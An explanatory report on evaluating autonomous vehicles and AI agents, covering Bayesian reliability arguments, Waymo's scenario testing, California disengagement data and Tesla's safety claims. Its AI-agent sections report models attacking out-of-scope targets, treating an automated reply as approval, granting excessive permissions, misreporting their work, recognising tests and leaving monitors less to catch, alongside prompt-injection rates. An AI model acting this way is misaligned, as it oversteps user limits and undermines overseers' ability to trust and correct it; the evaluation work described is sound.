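Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that some software needs. Developers also have evidence from simulations, design checks and experience with similar systems, which Bayesian statistics can combine with test results. Before the road test, an assessor judges how probable different failure rates are (the prior), then updates those probabilities as failure-free miles accumulate.

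A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has good grounds for such detail. When the test produces few failures or none, arbitrary choices in the prior can determine the result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) therefore develops a version of conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less detail. The assessor might state only 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the final claim.

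For a clean record, this worst case comes down to two possible cars. One only just meets the engineering goal, a failure rate of ε. The other is barely worse than p, the rate that the assessor hopes to claim. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, then after n clean miles the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the good car, and needs odds of 19 to 1 to reach 95% confidence. The road test therefore only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 10% confident has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, well above the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The table uses the same formula for other starting points.

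| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence does not need a road test. One who starts at 90% already has most of the final confidence, and is 90% confident of a stronger claim than the one being tested, namely that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Whether 69 million miles are enough therefore depends on the evidence for that 90%.

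Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest where that evidence might come from. A car's main driving software relies on machine learning, and engineers cannot yet prove such software correct. A separate system that only brings the car to a safe stop can be simple enough for conventional checks. The assessor would then ask what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks proved safe over long use. AI agents have almost no such track record yet, so a high prior probability that one is safe would rest largely on judgement.

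The method cannot support a claim of a lower failure rate than the engineering goal, however many failure-free miles the vehicle drives, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in anything better. Less demanding claims need far fewer miles. For a vehicle that inspects offshore rigs, Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of one failure per 1,000 miles, with an engineering goal ten times stricter. With 90% prior confidence, the claim needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 by the rule of three. Many agent tasks have targets closer to this one than to the human death rate, and developers can repeat those tasks automatically.

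Bayesian reasoning can also set the size of a stage. If every failure rate seems equally likely at first, then after n tasks without a failure, the chance of no failures is about 75% over the next n/3 tasks, 50% over the next n, and 9% over the next 10n. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that uses conservative priors to link each stage of a driverless fleet's deployment to a lower bound on the chance of completing a fixed amount of future driving without a failure. The early stages keep the risk small, and safe operation during them justifies longer ones.

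### RAND's case for early release

Even if a car's safety can't be proven before release, a regulator must still decide how safe it has to appear. In 2017 RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compared allowing cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It found that waiting never saved more lives in the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 and save 580,000.

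Early release led to fewer deaths in the long term in all 500 scenarios that RAND examined. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model calculates deaths from users' assumptions about how fast the cars will spread and improve, and does not predict either rate. The agreement among the scenarios is therefore only as convincing as the assumptions they share. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

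The argument starts from the harm caused by delay. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and people will go on dying while safer cars wait for approval. This is the argument's strongest premise, but it is specific to driving. Delaying an agent that books travel inconveniences its users but doesn't lead to deaths.

RAND also assumes that self-driving cars spread slowly. If they are introduced in 2020, they take 40 years to reach 80% of all miles driven. If they are introduced in 2040, they take 30 years, so they reach 80% in 2070 rather than 2060. Much of the difference in lives saved probably comes from this ten-year gap.

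The argument also assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer. Koopman and Wagner object that RAND treated safety at release as perfectly known, when it is the main thing in doubt. Demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used for the last row of their table. A regulator who applied the 10% rule could easily approve a car worse than a human driver. If cars 20% worse took over 1% of American driving, about 65 more people would die in a year. Analysts could detect a difference of that size in the crash figures only after those deaths had occurred.

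Koopman and Wagner nevertheless accept release under uncertainty, provided that developers first do as much testing and careful engineering as practicable, and then investigate near misses and other warning signs without waiting for fatal crashes. They reject the argument that a developer may set a low standard at release because later updates will fix the problems.

Most of the projected benefit depends on improvement after release. If cars that are 10% safer account for 5% of miles, they prevent about 185 deaths a year out of 37,000. RAND reasons that machine-learning systems improve by meeting varied roads and weather, so wide use would speed their progress. It concedes that waiting might cause few or no extra deaths if the cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, but considers such improvement implausible. It becomes more plausible if human-driven cars can collect much of the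 same data. GM is trying this with a fleet of data-collection vehicles, although such cars cannot record how other road users respond to the automated system's own decisions. Rapid improvement also makes safety harder to demonstrate statistically, because each substantial update weakens the old mileage as evidence.

This calculation could fail if the public loses trust. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash might halt the industry, and thought the right standard was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless licence after the 2023 pedestrian crash showed how quickly one crash can stop a deployment. A regulator who expects such a reaction has reason to ask for more than a 10% advantage, even if the only aim is to save lives.

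Finally, RAND counts total deaths without separating them by group. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in total deaths may still be wrong if one group gains at another's expense. Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists die each year, and that new cars change the figures to 60 and 30. Total deaths fall by 10%, which meets RAND's lower standard, but cyclists' deaths rise by half. The cyclists did not choose the new cars and get none of the convenience. Sober, attentive drivers may also be less safe in the new cars, because the average driver in RAND's comparison includes people who drive drunk. A regulator can partly address this by setting separate limits for cyclists and pedestrians, but each limit needs its own evidence, and the fewer deaths a group has, the more miles it takes to tell whether its risk has changed.

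## Tests before release: simulation, test tracks and model evaluations

Proving on the road that fatal failures are rare would take most developers years, and people could be hurt during the testing. Developers therefore also stage dangerous situations in simulation or on a closed track. A driver might go months without seeing a pedestrian run out from behind a parked van, but engineers can repeat that event hundreds of times with different speeds, distances and lighting. These tests measure how well a system copes with a situation but not how often the situation arises, so they can't produce a crash rate by themselves.

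### Waymo's scenario library

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that the robotaxi company Waymo ran before it carried passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The test covers situations where another road user does something unexpected and the car has to brake or swerve hard. United Nations guidelines also suggest scenario tests as part of certification.

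Waymo's engineers listed combinations of road users, road layouts and manoeuvres, then discarded those that could not lead to a conflict or that lay outside the car's operating conditions. They compared the rest with police crash records and with recordings of human crashes and near-crashes, which also supplied realistic speeds. They then turned each general description, such as a car pulling out of a driveway, into many specific scenarios with different speeds, gaps and parked vehicles blocking the view.

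Waymo's engineers started from the scenario library for Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where the company already ran driverless cars. The new areas had eight to nine times as many pedestrians as Chandler, and groups of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. The engineers therefore added scenes in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists.

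The baseline was a simulated human driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard, with reaction times fitted to data from real drivers. No real driver is always this attentive. The simulator also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best result, which no real driver can do. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, this simulated driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when responding to another driver's mistake.

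To pass, Waymo's software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the reference driver in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts. It also had to match the reference driver across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists. This grouping stops a good record with cars from hiding a poor one with cyclists. The software passed, but Waymo did not publish the collision counts, so outsiders can't tell by how much. Waymo also decides how quickly the reference driver reacts, and therefore how hard the test is.

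The test leaves out sensor failures, conflicts the car starts, and later collisions, such as another driver hitting the car after it brakes. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the test as one of several scenario-based programmes. Waymo uses hazard analysis and hardware tests to look for equipment failures.

### Checking the simulator against real drives

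If a simulator's images are clearer than a real car's cameras would produce, or its brakes act sooner, software can pass a test it would fail on the road. Waymo mostly uses sensor data recorded on a test track, where its staff act out encounters at a safe distance. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions and speeds in software to make a collision more likely. They generate a scene entirely by computer when it would be too dangerous to stage or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram line. They also slow each part of the simulated driving software to nearly the longest delay seen in real cars, because otherwise it would react too quickly.

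Before each driverless launch, Waymo runs about 70 scenarios both in simulation and on a test track with the same software, using soft dummies on the track that the car can safely hit. It requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, meaning it did not brake more effectively. Any remaining simulator errors should then tend to make the software look worse than it is.

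Seventy scenarios are about half a percent of the library. Because they need soft targets, they provide little direct evidence about fast conflicts with other vehicles. Kusano and colleagues also ran the same software through the simulator about ten times and found the scores barely changed. This repeatability is useful for comparing software versions, but the scores could still be consistently wrong.

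### Simulated distance and coverage

Volkswagen is developing a Level 3 system for China and says it can simulate the equivalent of 5 million kilometres of safety testing a day, using about 30 million segments of real road situations (UA.News, *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system*, retelling an Electrek report). It plans to double the daily distance. At the current rate, simulating the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated to support a claim about fatality rates would take about three months.

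Those miles could not support the same claim. Replaying an empty stretch of motorway a thousand times adds distance but almost no information, and if no segment contains a child chasing a ball, the software is never tested on one unless engineers add it. An outsider would need to know which hazards the segments contain, how widely engineers vary them, and how closely the simulated car matches a real one. Volkswagen can now make that comparison in Hefei, where its permit allows it to test the system on public roads but not to sell cars with it.

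TechNode's *Changan Automobile wins China's first license plate for Level 3 autonomous driving* (2025) reports the Chinese carmaker's claim of more than 5 million kilometres on roads in Chongqing, covering 191 driving scenarios, without an accident. By the rule of three, 5 million kilometres without a crash gives an upper bound on the crash rate of about one per 1.7 million kilometres, if the software and conditions stayed the same. This bound applies to the system together with any help from test drivers.

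Changan's 191 scenarios can't be compared directly with Waymo's 13,000, because one developer might count "a car cuts in" as a single scenario while another counts every combination of speed and distance separately. Changan's approval was much narrower than its testing might suggest. UA.News reports that the company's Level 3 car may travel at up to 50 km/h on designated expressways in Chongqing.

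### Capability, behaviour and safeguards in AI agents

In a capability test, evaluators switch off an AI model's protections and try to get its best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has a set of 95 hacking and security tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. A low score can support an argument that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, though a high score does not mean that it will attack anyone.

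A behaviour test checks whether a model stays within what its user asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released on 3 September, describes one based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. OpenAI removed the final turn of each conversation, then had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each generate that turn. Another language model simulated the results of the two models' commands.

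A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 grade 3 flags, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Neither received any at grade 4.

OpenAI checked this simulation too, by showing a judge model the real and simulated versions of a task and asking which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Missed misbehaviour could therefore explain some of the fall in flags, although OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the reasoning.

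OpenAI also tested the models in simulated workplaces. The instructions were ambiguous and the permissions confusing, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. Some runs included instructions on when the agent must stop and ask for approval, called a confirmation policy.

| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
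|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

These tasks were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not predict how often things go wrong in ordinary use. The policy made a large difference to Sol's purchases but did not reduce Astra's data leaks. Similarly, approval rules would not have stopped Meta's Muse from exposing private photos.

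A safeguard test measures whether protections hold under attack. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried 1,810 prompt injections on Astra. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something an agent reads, such as a web page. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, which were scored per attempt, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. The two sets of tests used different attacks, but the unit of measurement also affects the results, since an attack that works once in 500 attempts has about a 3% chance of working at least once in 15.

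Anthropic measured how often attacks succeeded as it widened access to a browser agent. In August 2025 it invited 1,000 subscribers to try Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model click and type in the user's browser. In tests before the pilot, malicious web instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without added protections and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan. The later test used an attacker that adapted its attempts, so its result is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic still considered 1% a meaningful risk. If 100,000 agents read the same malicious page, a 1% success rate would mean about 1,000 successful attacks.

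### GPT-6 Astra's out-of-scope attacks in simulation

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would stay within the limits of a security exercise. In each run, the model faced a difficult challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so it could not harm real systems. The classifiers that normally block cyberattacks were off.

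Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, although Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave GPT-5.5 a smaller set of tests.

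Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour. OpenAI's system card, published before AISI's own report, recorded it in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 after AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly. Two failures in 500 independent runs are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%, at 95% confidence. The first count is 12% of runs, well below 29.2%, so the rate probably depends heavily on how the evaluators set up and score the test.

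Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

The models had ranked the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. For one test, engineers took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and added a second way to get the answer, through a service the model was not authorised to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

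Both tests measured whether Astra stayed within limits, but OpenAI's test made a nearby service off limits, while AISI's did the same for open-source software on the internet. A model can evidently respect one kind of boundary and cross another, so a company that relied on either test alone could have reached the wrong conclusion about Astra. OpenAI published AISI's early findings in the system card and released the model with classifiers and monitoring to catch harmful actions.

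### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work to the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that in tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately report what it had or had not done.

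Another improvement, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, was that the model was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a tension between getting an agent to push through obstacles and keeping it within its limits. A locked file, for instance, may be a technical problem for the agent to solve or a sign that it should stop and ask.

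In this case, a model failed a gate because of its behaviour. The case also shows why developers need to repeat behaviour tests for each version, since GPT-6 Astra had done better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of scope and honesty, but the next version got worse. The press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short or compare it with later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI said the public version has stricter limits and requires separate verification for access to its cybersecurity functions.

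### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

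OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by using real past tasks, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI removed the cases in which Astra or Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this does not remove cases in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

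A model can also look worse than it is because it recognises a test. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in them. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that nobody could be harmed, the 29.2% rate would be much weaker evidence about how it behaves in real use. But AISI notes that models in earlier security incidents had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting out of scope.

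AISI reports that one of those incidents happened during its own testing, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a security challenge with live internet access. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and AISI thinks this may have contributed. That fits the simulated results, in which clearer limits greatly reduced the attacks.

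### Tests that models outgrow

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

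When a model succeeds every time, the test shows only a minimum level of ability. It can't show how much harder a network the model could break into. Evaluators can still compare two such models on cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, against $429 for the older model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a similar limit. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

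A model that gets a perfect score may not be able to do the same outside the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no security team responding to the attack, and that a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A low score also does not always mean low ability, since AISI has found that a model's measured capability changes when evaluators let it use more computing power.

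Once a model succeeds at the hardest available test, its developer can no longer argue that it lacks the ability to do harm. The case for release then depends on the model's behaviour and safeguards. OpenAI reached this point with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability.

### Failures nobody wrote a scenario for

Waymo used road trials to measure the gaps in its scenario library. When test drivers took over from the software, engineers simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the car was responding to someone else's action. The library did not cover 106 of them, about a quarter, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. The review could find only the kinds of conflict that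 had already occurred in the trials.

Evaluators of AI agents also learn from past failures. OpenAI wrote its test with the forbidden service after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. AISI based its supply-chain test on attacks that models had made on real software projects. AISI says that finding failures that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem.

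Replaying ordinary use can reveal some failures that nobody thought to test for. Waymo runs new software on old driving records for this reason. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the user's chat, source-control and task systems, and switched off approval for individual actions. But the replay contained only jobs that staff had given to earlier models, and people may give a more capable agent riskier work.

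## Trial operation under human supervision

Simulations and test tracks contain only the hazards that engineers thought to include. To find the rest, developers run a system in real conditions while a person limits the harm it can do. In shadow mode, a person does the whole job and the system only records what it would have done. A safety driver, usually a trained employee, lets the system drive and takes over when it goes wrong. In an early-access programme, selected customers supervise the system.

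### Shadow mode, safety drivers and early access

When software runs in shadow mode, engineers collect cases where it disagrees with the driver. At an investor event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, described using this method to train software to predict when a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Tesla sent a trial version to customers' cars, gathered examples of wrong predictions, retrained the software on them and repeated the process before letting the predictions affect the driving. A company can do much the same with an AI agent by having it draft refunds while staff handle the requests as usual.

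When the software and the driver disagree, either could be wrong. If the software would have slowed for a parked van and the driver didn't, the software may have been too cautious or the driver careless, so a person has to judge a sample of cases. Shadow mode also can't show what the software's choices would have led to. Suppose the software would have drifted slightly towards the kerb. The human driver stays in the middle of the lane, so a second later the software plans again from there. If the software had been driving, it might have kept drifting. Small errors can build up into situations that a human driver never gets into, and shadow mode collects no data on those situations.

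In trials with a safety driver, the software's decisions affect the situations it must handle next, until the driver takes over. Early-access programmes, which Rivian and Mercedes-Benz use, extend testing to a wider range of roads and journeys. But owners are not trained observers, and they take over for many reasons, such as to change lanes sooner or to spare a passenger a jerky stop.

### Replaying the moment of takeover

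When a safety driver brakes because a van is pulling out, nobody finds out whether the software would have braked half a second later or hit the van. Waymo simulates what might have happened next. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), engineers keep the real movements of everyone involved up to the takeover and simulate only the few seconds after it. If the replay ends in a collision or near miss, they can change the software and run the same moment again. The replays also exposed the gaps in Waymo's scenario library.

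Over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver, Waymo counted 18 real contacts, including very minor ones. Simulated replays predicted that another 29 would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over. Counting only the real contacts would therefore have missed about three-fifths of the total.

A replay also depends on assumptions about how other people would react. The van's driver might have stopped on seeing that the car was not slowing. Many more takeovers turn into collisions if engineers assume that nobody reacts than if they assume that everyone reacts quickly. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* names this as an area for further research. Waymo uses the replays as one form of what it calls simulated deployment, to estimate how the system would perform without a driver in a particular area. It considers neither simulation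 nor road driving sufficient on its own.

### California's disengagement reports

The longest public record of interventions comes from California. From 2014 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers the year to 30 November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used the figures in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* to argue that Nuro, which makes driving software, was not ready for a planned robotaxi service with Uber.

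| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |

Zoox's cars averaged three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo's, but the DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that developers use different vehicles, routes, testing strategies and reporting practices. A company that tests on wide suburban roads will usually record fewer disengagements than one testing the same software in a crowded city centre. Zoox's average is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 disengagements. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles.

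Even one company's figures are hard to compare over time, because companies do not have to report disengagements from services that run under a deployment permit. As a company moves its mature operations into public service, its reports cover only the remaining testing, which may involve newer software or harder places. Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in the data that Claims Journal (2020) reported, and 29,945 miles in 2020, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By this measure, its cars were about a third worse in 2025 than in 2020. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and it is impossible to tell from the totals alone whether its software got worse or its tests got harder.

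The number of takeovers also depends on how cautious the supervisor is. One safety driver may take over whenever a cyclist comes close, while another waits to see whether the car slows down. The first driver makes the test safer but records more takeovers, which makes the company's figures look worse. A company could therefore improve its average by telling its drivers to wait longer.

When interventions become less frequent, it is hard to tell whether the driving has improved or the supervisors have become more relaxed. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans, 2025) analyses 183 interventions over more than 14,000 km driven remotely by 25 trainees, with a safety driver on board. Interventions became much less frequent within a trainee's first 400 km. The trainees were probably learning, as Hans concludes, but the safety drivers may also have become more relaxed about people they had watched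 for hours.

Some researchers have tried to estimate crashes from disengagements. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) cites an average of one crash for every 178 disengagements. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* treats one disengagement per 60,000 miles as equivalent to a potential crash every 750,000 to 3 million miles, which implies one potential crash for every 12 to 50 disengagements. These ratios differ by a factor of about 3 to 14. No fixed ratio can work for every company, because a cautious safety driver often takes over when no crash would have followed.

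California adopted new rules in April 2026 that drop the disengagement reporting requirement. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that this reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because companies had to include precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that stops the software from driving reliably. They must also report vehicles that get stuck, traffic violations and hard braking. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

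Hard braking is easier to compare because a sensor can measure it, but the braking data will not include cases where a car should have braked and didn't. The system-failure measure came from industry comments on the draft rules, and it may leave out takeovers where nothing malfunctioned but the software misjudged a gap. Supervised testing remains compulsory. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that a car developer must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one.

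### Tesla's 25-fold improvement

On 21 November 2026, Tesla announced that version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its Level 2 system, had begun rolling out to a first group of customers. According to the release notes, new image-processing software improved the "critical intervention rate" 25-fold, but Tesla did not define a critical intervention or give the figures it had compared. Phil Duan, who leads some of Tesla's self-driving work, went further, writing that version 15 was 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet.

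Much of Tesla's reported improvement could come from how it counts driver takeovers. Suppose drivers took over 100 times with the old version, and replays predicted a collision in four of those cases. A company that counted all 100 takeovers for the old version but only predicted collisions for the new one would report a 25-fold improvement even if the software had not changed. There is no evidence that Tesla did this, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

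With version 15, Tesla also made the cabin camera's attention checks less strict in the faster driving modes. Drivers who look away more will probably intervene less often, whether or not the software needs less help. Intervention rates also depend on the mix of roads. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an analysis by the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026), notes that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026, according to Tesla's safety reports. City driving normally requires more interventions, so that shift would make a new version look worse than it is.

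Tesla announced the figure when customers were only beginning to receive the software, so it presumably came from the company's own tests or replays. To judge it, outsiders would need to know how it was defined, and the number of interventions and miles driven for each version on each type of road. Duan's claim also holds only if drivers catch the same share of mistakes as before. If they become less attentive, crashes will fall by less than the 25-fold drop in the need for help.

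### Tesla's Robotaxi with monitors aboard

Tesla began its Robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, carrying invited riders in Model Y cars with a safety monitor in each. It later opened the service to the public. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports that the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), contacted Tesla within weeks of the launch about videos of cars braking erratically and driving on the wrong side of the road.

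By January 2026 Tesla had reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin to NHTSA. Most caused only property damage, but Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* (2026) notes that Tesla had revised its report on a July crash to record an injury that required hospital treatment. The news site Electrek estimated that the robotaxis had driven about 800,000 miles, which works out to one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that an average American driver has a minor crash every 229,000 miles, so Electrek concluded that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often.

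The gap between robotaxi and human crash rates depends on the human baseline. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, put the rate for the first nine robotaxi crashes at one per 55,000 miles. Human drivers have a police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles, which would make the robotaxi rate about nine times the human rate. But drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. Jacobs gives one crash per 200,000 miles as a more realistic human figure, which reduces the gap to less than fourfold.

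The kinds of crash differ as well. Tesla's 14 include a collision with a bus while the robotaxi was stationary and two cases in which a car reversed into a pole or tree. A human driver who backed into a pole might never report it. Some of the crashes also provide little evidence about the software. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in two of them. In one, the operator drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence after the monitor had asked for help.

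Electrek also compared Tesla with Waymo, which it put at one crash per 98,000 miles. Tesla had only 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, so its true rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. That range includes Waymo's rate, so the record is weak evidence that Tesla's cars were worse, although Waymo's cars had nobody aboard to prevent crashes. The gap between Tesla's record and its figure for human drivers, one crash per 229,000 miles, is too large for chance alone to explain, but the two figures may not count the same kinds of crash.

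The most useful number for deciding whether to remove the monitors would have been how often they prevented a crash. Federal crash reports contain only the collisions the monitors failed to prevent. Tesla's other service, in the San Francisco Bay Area, keeps a person in the driver's seat and had passed a million miles by October 2025, according to Electrek. It did not provide the number either, because it uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and California's disengagement reports excluded systems below Level 3.

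### Nearly 2 million miles without monitors

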